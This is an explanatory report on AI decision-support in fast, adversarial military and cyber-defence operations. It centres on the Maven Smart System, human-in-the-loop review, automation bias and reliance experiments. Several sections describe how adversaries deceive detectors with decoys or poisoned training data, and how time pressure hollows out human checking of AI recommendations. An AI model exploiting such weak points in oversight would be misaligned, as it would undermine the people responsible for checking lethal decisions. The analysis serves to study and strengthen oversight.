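# AI in fast-paced, high-stakes, adversarial operations: what goes wrong and what human oversight and team design must provide

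## What these operations are and how AI is used in them

Armed forces and teams that defend computer networks use artificial intelligence (AI) to find threats in large volumes of data, rank them, suggest responses and sometimes start those responses. Much of this AI is in decision-support systems, which analyse information and recommend an action for a person to approve or reject. For example, a system might show an artillery officer a list of possible targets to choose from, or prompt an analyst to disconnect an infected laptop from a company's network.

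The software is used mainly because sensors collect far more than people can look at. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, cites this estimate.

### Fast-paced, high-stakes and adversarial

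In this report, work is fast-paced when people have between seconds and hours to act after noticing a problem. The crew of the American destroyer USS Carney, which defended shipping in the Red Sea against missiles and drones from Yemen's Houthi movement, had only seconds. For each missile, they had to decide whether it was inbound and within reach, and make sure nobody was out on deck. Task & Purpose, a military news site, reported the captain's estimate that the whole sequence took "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds".

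The deadline in that case depended on the missile, but in other operations commanders choose it. The American cycle for planning air strikes takes 72 hours from a commander's guidance to the first sorties, a timetable that dates from the Vietnam War. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) argue in *Beyond Targeting* that AI could shorten it considerably. One of them saw the delay repeatedly frustrate General Tommy Franks during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Who sets the deadline matters for oversight because a ship's crew cannot get more time, while a headquarters that has chosen a faster pace can usually slow down to check something.

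High-stakes means that errors kill people or cannot be undone. In 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, and in 2015 an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. Both happened before current AI systems existed, so a fair judgement of AI in this work has to compare it with people, who also make such mistakes.

The work is adversarial because an opponent observes it, adapts to it and tries to deceive the people and machines involved. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, describes a first night in a command post at Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine, in January 2025. The first task was to make a fake radio call, because the staff knew that Russian forces were listening. Anyone who uses intercepted calls to locate troops, with or without software, takes in a false report that looks like the true ones. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown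 University, lists deception among the things that skew the data military AI depends on.

Surgeons and airline pilots also work in haste with lives at risk, and much of what researchers know about people and automation comes from hospitals and cockpits. What those settings mostly lack is the opponent. The pattern that a tumour makes on a scan stays the same after a hospital buys software to detect it, so a test on last year's scans is a fair guide to next year's. An army that knows software is hunting its tanks can cover them, build decoys or park them somewhere the software has never seen a tank, and last year's test score then tells its enemy rather little. (The line is not perfectly clean. Bacteria evolve resistance to drugs, and airports do have to think about hijackers.)

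An opponent also limits what anyone can predict. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) draws a comparison with weather, which forecasters can predict reliably only about a week ahead, even though it follows known physical laws and instruments measure it constantly. The impact point of a ballistic missile is easier to predict. An enemy commander's next move is much harder, and the paper likens it to rock, paper, scissors. It also notes that a thousand flips of a fair coin will show that the odds are even but leave the next flip just as uncertain. An opponent is arguably harder to predict than the coin, because an opponent can adapt once somebody has worked out the odds.

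### One recommendation, from sensor to damage assessment

On a summer evening in 2020, soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps sat in a command post in North Carolina, reviewing satellite images that an AI program had already scanned. The program had marked a decommissioned tank as a target. The soldiers agreed, and the system sent a message to a truck-mounted rocket launcher. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes the event briefly and leaves out many of the steps involved. The corps was developing the Maven Smart System, an AI-assisted platform built by Palantir that the US military uses to combine intelligence and plan strikes. Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) describes how the corps processed targets in exercises, and CSIS describes what users see on the screen. Together, these accounts give the following sequence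 for a target like that tank.

1. Satellites, drones, radars, intercepted signals and written reports feed the system. The American headquarters for the Middle East connected 179 data sources to Maven in 2024. People intervene here by deciding where the sensors point, which also settles what the system has no chance of finding.

2. Software fuses the data, which means that it puts everything on one map and links reports that seem to concern the same object. Analysts used to do this by hand across separate systems, sometimes from printouts. Drew Cukor, who founded the project behind Maven, recalled that gathering the data took 97 per cent of their time. An analyst can still break a false link, for instance when the software has merged two vehicles into one.

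3. A computer-vision model detects objects in the images and draws a yellow box round each possible target. An analyst can confirm or reject the label. If the model has missed a tank there is no box to reject, and only someone who looks at the raw image will find it.

4. Staff cut the list down to valid and lawful targets and rank what is left. They can strike the tank off, move it down or ask for another look.

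5. The system drafts a plan. An algorithm proposes aircraft or launchers that could attack the tank and ranks them, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The result is a course of action: a plan option that states who does what, with which means, where and when. The user can pick a lower-ranked option or none of them.

6. The request goes up the chain of command, where a commander approves it, refuses it or holds it back.

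7. Once a person has approved, Maven sends the target data and the firing order straight to the artillery's own control system, and nobody has to retype anything. For an unguided rocket the last chance to stop comes at launch.

8. Sensors look at the place again, and analysts judge whether the tank is destroyed. They store the verdict in the system, where it feeds the next list of targets. An analyst who corrects a wrong verdict can prevent a needless second strike, or prompt a necessary one.

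A person can step in at every stage, but the commander at the approval stage mostly sees what the earlier stages have passed along. If a sensor was pointed the wrong way or two reports were wrongly joined, the approval screen will not show the error unless somebody at an earlier stage noticed it.

A cyber-defence team works through much the same chain. Laptops, servers and network equipment send logs, software links events involving the same account or machine, and a detection model raises an alert. The system ranks the alerts by severity and proposes a response, such as isolating a machine, disabling an account or blocking an address. An analyst approves it, or a rule the team wrote in advance lets the software act at once. Afterwards the team looks for signs that the intruder is still inside. Many of these responses are reversible, since an administrator can restore a wrongly disabled account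 in minutes, and this makes it easier to let the software act before an analyst approves. The effects of data theft or an automatic shutdown at a power company are much harder to undo.

### In the loop, on the loop, and actually checking

A machine with a human in the loop acts only after a person approves, while one with a human on the loop acts unless a supervising person stops it in time. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), which explains Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons to the US Congress, applies both terms to weapons and adds "human out of the loop" for a weapon that selects and attacks targets with no further human intervention. The labels depend on who selects the target, so a missile that steers itself still counts as having a human in the loop if a person picked its target.

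Since the 1980s, the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems have been able to engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically under human supervision, once their operators switch that function on. With the Carney's nine to 20 seconds, a supervisor of such a system would have a few moments to stop an engagement. Maven's strike process is in-the-loop, because a person approves each strike.

That arrangement guarantees that a person gives permission, but not that they check whether the recommendation is right. Checking requires evidence besides the recommendation, the skill to interpret it, and time. An officer who sees a yellow box around a tank can confirm in a second that the shape looks like a tank. But the officer needs another sensor or a phone call to find out whether the tank is a decoy, whether the picture is three hours old, or whether a family is sheltering next door.

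Review time is how long a person has to check a recommendation before it must be acted on or dropped. Some published goals would leave very little of it. Probasco writes that Army leaders hope firing units using Maven will make a thousand decisions in an hour, each one choosing or dismissing a target. If 20 people shared that work, did nothing else, and had only one person check each target, they would have 72 seconds per target. That is enough time to look at a picture, but probably too little to get a second source on anything doubtful.

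Observers of Maven disagree about whether checking has suffered. CSIS holds that the system can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", though its figures cover speed and staffing, not errors. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project, is more pessimistic. According to GZERO Media's (2026) summary of her view, commanders still make the final call, but the process beneath them moves so fast that the ability to cross-check is eroding. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco suggest how both could be partly right. Software that holds every source in one place makes double-checking easier, but staff who believe it has already cross-checked everything may stop doing so themselves. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other available information shows it is wrong. The National Academies'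 *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) cites experiments in which people overseeing a faulty aid tended to repeat its errors.

A human-machine team consists of people and AI systems sharing one task, and it should be judged by the result they reach together. Testing the software and training the officer separately is not enough, because an accurate detector and a careful officer can still make a poor team if the officer cannot tell when the detector is unreliable. Probasco and colleagues urge commanders to ask what the team can and cannot do "as a single system".

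### The Maven Smart System in late 2026

Maven grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, at first mainly to help analysts get through drone video. Google worked on it early but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir took over soon afterwards. The government owns the current platform, which the Pentagon's AI chief said has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). With one shared picture, staff copy much less information between systems and make far fewer copying errors, but a mistake in the picture reaches everyone who uses it.

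Analysts now work with the results of image detection through large language models, the technology behind chatbots. They can ask questions in ordinary English, look for patterns across thousands of detections and get help developing courses of action. Anthropic's Claude was the first model used this way. After Anthropic refused to drop terms restricting the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk in 2026. The designation requires Pentagon suppliers to stop using Claude in their Pentagon work, and Anthropic has challenged it in court.

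The Maven Smart System grew from about 20,000 users in May 2025 to 50,000 in January 2026. By September 2026, after the war with Iran had begun, it had more than 100,000, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands on 1 October, and the Coast Guard has included it in its plans. NATO (2026) announced that the alliance's own version had reached full technical operational capability on 22 June.

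These counts are a limited measure of Maven's role in targeting, because they may include users who have no part in strikes. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, notes that marines also use Maven to file routine situation reports. Training has lagged behind Maven's spread. In early 2026, Army instructors were still developing a standard eight-hour course for operators, according to the U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*.

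Maven's supporters most often cite a figure from the 18th Airborne Corps' exercises, in which about 20 people matched the output of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That is a striking gain in efficiency, which the corps' commander had asked for. But Probasco's account gives no rate of wrong targets for either cell, and the exercises ended with live rounds fired at practice targets, not at an enemy that would try to hide. Former officials interviewed in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) thought that the software had largely worked in that war and that the people behind it may have been unable to keep up. The evidence needs to show whether people and machines together make better decisions in this kind of work than either would alone, and how that depends on the time they have, the quality of their information and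 the adversary's skill at deceiving them.

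## Theory: how haste, changing goals, poor information and deception weaken AI advice

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information from the information at hand, so software that identifies a blurred shape in a satellite image is predicting. Judgement means deciding how much the possible outcomes matter, such as how valuable it is to destroy a rocket launcher and how much danger to the family next door that could justify. AI supplies the prediction. Poor information and deception make the data behind it less reliable, changing goals mean the prediction is used with an outdated judgement, and haste takes away the time people might have used to notice these problems.

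### Haste

The military theory of why speed wins comes largely from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who had flown F-86 fighters in Korea. Boyd described combat as a repeating cycle in which each side must observe, orient (work out what the observations mean), decide and act, which soldiers call the OODA loop. A pilot who completes the cycle faster than an opponent gains a decisive edge, because the slower pilot keeps reacting to a situation that has already changed. *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making* (Raska, 2025) traces how this idea about dogfights spread into American doctrine for whole armies.

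In his later briefings, Boyd put less weight on speed than his admirers often do. He made orientation the centre of the cycle and argued that the real advantage came from disrupting the opponent's understanding of events. Acting quickly on a wrong understanding of the situation only leads to mistakes sooner. Raska's account of the air war over Vietnam gives this some support. American pilots' radar-guided Sparrow missile succeeded less than 12 per cent of the time, and the Navy improved its results dramatically through realistic combat training.

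AI speeds up observing and much of orienting, which should in principle leave people more time to check. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a headquarters has an hour to decide on each target, and its staff spend 50 minutes collecting and comparing reports and the other ten checking. New software then does the collecting and comparing in five minutes. The staff now have 55 minutes to check if the headquarters keeps the one-hour deadline, but if it cuts the deadline to ten minutes, they have only five, half as long as before the software arrived.

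Goldfarb and Lindsay expect this kind of pressure because earlier machines that eased one part of the cycle tended to strain the others. Probasco and colleagues attribute it to organisations, whose assumptions about speed and staffing push commanders to "do more with less".

### Changing goals

Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that as AI makes prediction easier, good data and clear judgement become more valuable, just as demand for butter rises when bread gets cheaper. Someone still has to decide which predictions are worth acting on. If commanders can say in advance what to do in every case, a machine can apply that one judgement to thousands of predictions. Otherwise, each prediction needs a fresh judgement, and much of that work falls to junior staff.

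The two authors sort military tasks by how much data there is and how hard the judgement is:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear judgement | Machines have the advantage (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| Difficult judgement | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

In the top right cell, the goal is clear enough to make automating the task tempting, but the data are too limited for reliable predictions.

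A change of goal can suddenly move a task from one cell to another. Suppose software ranks enemy launchers by how soon they could fire. When ceasefire talks open, the commander decides to strike only launchers that are about to fire, and none near the town where the delegates are meeting. Until somebody changes the settings, the list will keep its old order. An accuracy test would find nothing wrong, because every launcher listed is real and every estimated firing time is correct. The data may also no longer be relevant, because sensors that have been pointed at launcher sites for months will have recorded little about the roads around the town.

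Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote before large language models entered military planning, and their argument is weaker now wherever somebody has written the new goal down. A current model could read the commander's new order and re-rank the list in seconds, probably sooner than the staff would. It helps little when the commander has not yet decided how much a launcher matters compared with the talks, or when two allies disagree about it. A model can predict what the commander would choose, but the commander still has to choose. Brenner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, likewise concludes that AI will improve planning but that leaders cannot rely on it for judgement.

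Goldfarb and Lindsay argue more broadly, including in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), that reliance on AI makes people more important in war. They expected headquarters to need more educated staff and more coordination. In the 18th Airborne Corps' exercises, about 20 people did the targeting work of 2,000. That result fits the claim only if "more important" means that each person carries more responsibility. As a forecast of the number of staff in a targeting cell, the claim looks wrong so far.

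### Poor information

More data can remove some kinds of uncertainty. For example, tomorrow's satellite pass may show whether a covered vehicle is a launcher or a fuel truck. Other uncertainty remains however much data anyone collects. If everything observable leaves an enemy column equally likely to take either of two roads, even the best possible model will predict the wrong road half the time. More generally, if the more likely of two outcomes has probability *p*, the lowest possible error rate is 1 − *p*. A bigger model may get closer to that minimum.

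Most military predictions probably have error well above the unavoidable minimum, because the data are scarce and unbalanced. Probasco and colleagues point out that there are at most hundreds of uprisings to learn from, but orders of magnitude more weather records. Simulated data can fill such gaps for missiles and ships, because engineers understand their physics and can test it, but simulations of crowds or governments can't be checked in a comparable way. Friendly forces can also skew the data. A unit with a bad radio disappears from the map, while one busy sensor can send so much data that its area looks more important than it is.

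Intelligence collection can also reinforce existing assumptions. A defence AI expert whom Raska interviewed described sending sensors where earlier analysis pointed, and then analysing what the staff already believed they needed to know. An army can gather a lot of data this way and still have none on an area that nobody thought to watch.

Distribution shift, a difference between the conditions an AI system was trained on and those it is used in, can cause errors even when nobody is trying to fool the system. Models of shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail in 2020 when the pandemic changed people's habits. Probasco and colleagues also give the example of a model that learned to spot flooded buildings in pictures of Houston but may do badly in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different.

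The wording of a prediction can hide all this. An officer who is told "There is a 90% chance of an uprising" has nothing to check. Probasco and colleagues prefer a statement that in 90 per cent of past cases with the same three warning signs, unrest followed within a given number of weeks. The officer can then ask how many cases there were and whether they resembled this one.

### Deception

A detector's accuracy is an average over whatever its testers showed it. If the test pictures fall into groups, and group *k* makes up a share *w* of the pictures and the detector gets a fraction *q* of that group right, then

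overall accuracy = *w*₁*q*₁ + *w*₂*q*₂ + … 

In a war, the opponent sets many of these shares. If it learns which group the detector handles worst, it can make that group larger by building decoys, parking under trees or driving only in fog. The overall figure can then collapse even if every *q* stays as the testers measured it.

Adversaries can go beyond camouflage. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that if AI becomes good at solving a problem, "a savvy adversary will attempt to change the problem". The adversary might adopt unrecorded tactics, pursue unanticipated aims, or poison training data. It might also present legally or morally fraught targets, so that a correct detection leads to an argument about whether to strike. In Boyd's terms, these are all attacks on orientation. Raska warns that false inputs to AI could cause mistaken targeting or unintended escalation.

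Successful deception also damages the feedback that would expose it. An analyst who mistakes a burning decoy for a burning launcher records a success, which then counts as evidence that the detector works. Unlike with an honest mistake, the enemy is actively trying to keep the error hidden.

### A worked example

This example uses invented figures to show how the pressures combine. A region holds 10,000 vehicles, of which 1 per cent, or 100, are rocket launchers. That 1 per cent is the base rate, the share of real cases among everything the system examines. The detector has 95 per cent sensitivity, so it flags 95 of every 100 launchers, and 95 per cent specificity, so it correctly leaves 95 of every 100 ordinary vehicles unflagged. It wrongly flags the other 5 per cent of the 9,900 ordinary vehicles, which is 495.

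The enemy now adds 200 decoys, and the detector flags 80 per cent of them. The analysts have ten working hours in total to review the alerts.

| | Without decoys | With 200 decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers flagged | 95 | 95 |
| Ordinary vehicles flagged | 495 | 495 |
| Decoys flagged | 0 | 160 |
| All alerts | 590 | 750 |
| Share of alerts that are launchers | 16.1% | 12.7% |
| Review time per alert | 61 seconds | 48 seconds |

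Five alerts in six are false even before the enemy does anything, because launchers are rare. The decoys then make the alerts less trustworthy and leave less time to check each one. Checking the decoys at 48 seconds apiece takes more than two of the ten analyst-hours, so they help the enemy even if the analysts reject every one.

The reviewers determine how many of the detector's 655 false alerts reach the commander. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of them passes 131, while one who is swayed by the machine's verdict and catches only 40 per cent passes 393. If neither ever rejects a real launcher, about 42 per cent of the targets that the careful reviewer approves are real, against 19 per cent for the swayed one, even though both use the same detector.

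The general rule takes two lines. Call the number of false alerts *F* and the number of true alerts *T*, and let *M* be the launchers that the machine missed. Let *a* be the share of false alerts that people accept and *r* the share of true alerts that they reject. Then

wrong approvals = *a* × *F* 
missed launchers = *M* + *r* × *T*

Once the software and the enemy have fixed *F*, *T* and *M*, the team's errors depend only on *a* and *r*. Automation bias raises *a*. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement, raises *r*. Appropriate reliance, following AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, keeps both low. In this example, raising *a* by ten percentage points adds about 65 wrong approvals, and raising *r* by ten points adds nine or ten missed launchers.

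Improving the reviewer can therefore prevent more false alerts from being accepted than improving the detector. Raising specificity to 97 per cent cuts the false alerts from 655 to 457. The swayed reviewer still accepts 60 per cent of these, or 274, about twice as many as the careful reviewer accepts with the old detector. If staff trust the improved detector more, *a* may also rise and cancel some of the gain.

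Testing analysts on their own will not reveal *a*. An analyst might mistake one in ten randomly chosen trucks for a launcher, but will probably do worse on the trucks the machine has wrongly flagged, even without being swayed by it, because those trucks look the most like launchers. The example also generously assumes that decoys are no harder to reject than ordinary trucks. If the careful reviewer catches only half the decoys, wrong approvals rise from 131 to 179.

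### What supervising a machine does to people

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* gave the classic account of why *a* tends to be high. Designers automate a task because they think people are unreliable at it. They then leave people the parts that the designers could not automate, along with the job of watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Taking over demands more skill than routine work, but the operator no longer gets the routine practice that builds the skill. Also, if an organisation uses a computer because it decides faster or weighs more evidence than a person can, a person has no good way to check its decisions as it makes them.

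The National Academies, drawing on about 40 years of automation research, describe several ways this happens. While a system works well, its supervisors get bored or turn to other tasks, and then a sudden spike of work overwhelms them. They also lose situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. For example, someone who has plotted every vehicle by hand knows that the convoy on the coast road was not there yesterday, but someone who has only confirmed the software's detections may not. Supervisors who lack this awareness are slower to notice that something is wrong and to understand what it is. The skills needed to work without the system fade with disuse, and newcomers may never acquire them. The committee thought this loss would hurt most when a cyber attack compromises the software or an opponent changes tactics quickly.

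These effects should depend on how good the machine is. A reviewer who has approved 99 correct alerts in a row has little reason to look hard at the hundredth. With the detector in the worked example, seven alerts in eight are false, and a bored reviewer might well start dismissing everything, real launchers included. So the theory predicts wrong approvals with a precise detector and missed targets with a noisy one. A single figure for "human error" would hide the difference. (Most of this research also predates modern AI. The committee judged that it carries over, and laboratory experiments have since measured automation bias with AI advice directly.)

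### When both sides automate

In the examples so far, only one side has had fast software, but fast programs can also react to one another. On 6 May 2010, in the "flash crash", American share and futures prices fell by more than 5 per cent in a few minutes and rebounded almost as quickly. A joint report that September by the two market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, described a program that was selling a large block of futures at a pace tied to recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and resold them to one another, which raised the volume and led the first program to sell faster. Each program did what its designers intended. An automatic five-second halt on the futures exchange was enough to steady prices. Other analysts have disputed how much of the fall that one sale caused.

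Speed is dangerous in such a loop because it leaves people less time to step in before the response grows large. Suppose that each side's software responds to any rise in the other's activity with a rise 1.2 times as large. After ten exchanges, the response is about six times the size of the first move. At one exchange an hour, staff have ten hours to see what is happening and telephone somebody, but at one a second they have only ten seconds. If the multiplier is 0.8 instead, the exchange dies away at either speed, because the responses grow only when the multiplier is above 1.

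Two hostile forces would have no shared exchange to halt them both, and nobody could cancel a strike afterwards the way exchanges cancelled the wildest trades of that afternoon. Lindsay (2024), in *The More Dismal Science*, expects clashes with automated forces to be "highly chaotic and uncertain", which would make it harder for either government to judge how seriously to take a threat. Yet he and Goldfarb had earlier questioned the common view that AI will make wars faster and accidental escalation more likely. They thought an opponent would avoid a contest of speed and drag the war out. A war could include clashes that end in seconds and still last years. The evidence for runaway military clashes is still mostly analogy.

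### The 2022 list of AI's limits, four years on

The case for keeping people involved rests partly on AI's limits, and those have changed. In 2022 the National Academies listed four main ones. AI was brittle, doing badly in situations its training had not covered. It struggled to recognise objects in noisy surroundings. It carried hidden biases from its training data. It also had no model of cause and effect, so it could not predict the effects of an action. The committee did not expect these limits to change soon, and judged that AI would stay "inadequate for recognizing and operating in most novel situations".

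A direct test of that forecast appeared in March 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them, but the leading models at the time scored under 1 per cent. By November, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had scored 100 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 97.72 per cent.

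ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, an earlier model in the series, wrote down the rules of each game in a compact notation of its own and used them to plan sequences of moves. On 96 per cent of levels it needed fewer actions than the median human player. In a separate trial with programming tools, it wrote a model of a maze's moving patrols, then checked its predictions against what it saw. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that AI has no model of causation. Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, accepts in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that Astra builds symbolic models of the world, and regards their robustness as the key question.

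The scores also depend heavily on the surrounding software. Astra got 62.7 per cent on the standard test setup and 99.9 per cent on one that preserved its internal reasoning between moves. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 also needed the second kind of setup to get its perfect score. Smaller models scored far lower, with Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82 per cent in October and Inkling 2 Small at 2.55 per cent in November. A drone or vehicle that has lost its link to a data centre would probably have to run a model closer in size to these.

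AI forecasting has improved almost as fast. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie (p = 0.935). They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result against an elite group of human forecasters on a separate benchmark.

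Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that the answers to some ForecastBench questions are too easy to look up, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, and that the leading systems may partly be restating prediction-market prices. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells human forecasts. The objection about prices still matters for war, because AI systems can't draw on market odds to predict which road a military column will take tonight.

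Neither result settles what happens against an opponent who adapts. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed, deterministic rules and closed-ended goals. The games also pause until the player moves and allow learning by trial and error, which a commander choosing targets can rarely do. The maze's patrols are the closest thing to an enemy, but they do not change their routes when Astra works them out. Forecasting questions often concern hostile governments, but those governments do not choose their actions to make a particular bot wrong.

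A system that can learn a strange game in a few moves may also relearn quickly when an enemy changes tactics, possibly sooner than a staff that has to rewrite its manuals, but only if it gets accurate feedback. In the games, the system sees what each move actually did, whereas an enemy with good decoys can make it record a success that never happened. A fairer test would use an opponent who has access to the model and can change tactics between rounds.

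On this evidence, the committee was wrong about novel situations with stable rules, at least for the largest models. The two tests do little to challenge its points about perception and hidden bias, since neither involves a smeared lens or a jammed radio.

### The case for speed

People are a weak safeguard too. They get tired and panic, and an analyst will pay less attention to the seven-hundredth alert of a night shift than to the first. A detector's sensitivity does not drop during the shift. The National Academies committee expects AI to offer speed, endurance and the ability to keep working where people have little chance to control it, but only if the software is robust and fits well with its users.

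Delay can also harm people. Probasco and colleagues cite General Colin Powell's rule that a commander needs at least 40 per cent of the information to decide, but that waiting for more than 70 per cent usually means deciding too late. The case for automating defence against an incoming missile is strong. The missile's path follows physical laws and the crew's aim is not in dispute, so the task is close to the cell in Goldfarb and Lindsay's table where machines do best. Deception is still possible, but a crew with nine seconds to respond could not uncover it.

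The choice is harder for the launchers in the worked example. Suppose that the analysts spend three minutes on each alert and so catch 95 per cent of false alerts. They can then check only 200 of the 750 alerts in ten hours. If they pick those at random, they will find about 25 launchers and wrongly approve strikes on about nine other vehicles. The 48-second review found 95 launchers and wrongly approved 131 strikes. Checking slowly therefore avoids about 122 wrong strikes but leaves about 70 more launchers free to fire. Slow checking is the better policy unless leaving one launcher free to fire does more harm than about 1.75 wrong strikes. The software cannot determine how these harms compare, and a commander who has not decided this before the alerts arrive will have to do so within the 48 seconds allowed for reviewing an alert.

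## Laboratory experiments on people who decide with AI advice

Researchers can measure how often people accept wrong advice and reject right advice. Participants usually judge a case alone, see an AI's recommendation, and then give a final answer. The researchers ensure that some of the recommendations are wrong. They use the first answer to tell whether someone who agrees with a wrong recommendation followed it or had already made the same mistake. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of reliance on AI, and in 20 of them participants judged both before and after seeing the advice.

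### Measuring reliance

Suppose that an analyst sorts 100 pictures of vehicles into launchers and trucks. The analyst gets 70 right alone, and the AI gets 80 right. These invented figures show what happens when the analyst sees the AI's answers and can change their own:

| Analyst's first answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 12 |
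| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 |

Overreliance is the share of wrong recommendations that are followed by a wrong final answer, here 14 of 20, or 70 per cent. Underreliance is the share of right recommendations that are followed by a wrong final answer, here 8 of 80, or 10 per cent. These correspond roughly to *a* and *r* in the earlier rule for team errors.

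The 70 per cent figure is harsh on the analyst, who had already got ten of those 14 pictures wrong before seeing any advice. Newer measures therefore count only the pictures on which the analyst and the AI initially disagreed. Relative AI reliance is how often a person who was wrong switches to the AI's right answer (12 out of 20, or 60 per cent). Relative self-reliance is how often a person who was right resists the AI's wrong answer (6 out of 10, also 60 per cent).

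The advice caused four new errors. A researcher could report them as 4 per cent of all pictures, 20 per cent of the wrong recommendations, or 40 per cent of the cases in which the analyst was right and the AI was wrong. Published studies use all three measures, so readers can't properly interpret a reported rate without knowing which one it is.

The analyst's final score is 78. This is higher than the 70 they scored alone, but lower than the AI's 80 and the 90 they would have scored by choosing the right answer every time they and the AI disagreed.

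### Pairs against the better partner

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23 standard deviations.

Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a successor by the same three researchers, covers only generative AI and draws on 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.35 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). That interval includes the older figure, so there is no good evidence that the shortfall has grown or shrunk. AI agents did the searching,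 reading and data extraction for the new analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

The shortfall is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results in the new analysis, because most experimenters never tested the AI alone. The results also vary so much between experiments that the average is a poor forecast for any particular headquarters. Researchers identify "the better partner" after scoring the answers, but a commander has to guess beforehand which partner is better, and an enemy can change which one is by building a new kind of decoy.

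### West Point cadets and the general public

Few of these experiments involve soldiers. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 members of the public. The latter came from nine countries, had attended university and were no older than 25.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. A guide showed them three features to look for: the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten more aircraft, with ten or seven seconds for each. A "team member" then offered a recommendation, and they could keep their answer or change it.

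The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, and whether its recommendation was right. They also varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing. In some rounds, participants received no advice and their first answer stood.

To measure automation bias, they used only the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the guide.

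| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after advice, all rounds | 14% | 23% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, as a share of rounds with wrong AI advice (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| "Algorithm aversion", as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

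The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did, and the difference is statistically significant on both measures. The true difference is probably larger than the table shows, because only someone who starts with the right answer can switch to a wrong one, and the cadets probably started right more often. If both groups' first answers were right as often as in practice, wrong advice changed about 11 per cent of the cadets' right answers and 35 per cent of the public's.

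The aversion figures are less informative. The cadets had 516 easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice was right in about half of them. Kahn and colleagues count 229 rejections of right advice, which would mean that the cadets rejected it almost nine times in ten. But the cadets got 77 per cent right in practice and can hardly have been wrong that often, so the count probably includes cadets who were already right and had nothing to change. The finding that soldiers and civilians are equally averse to algorithms therefore rests on a measure that may count agreement with the advice as rejection of it.

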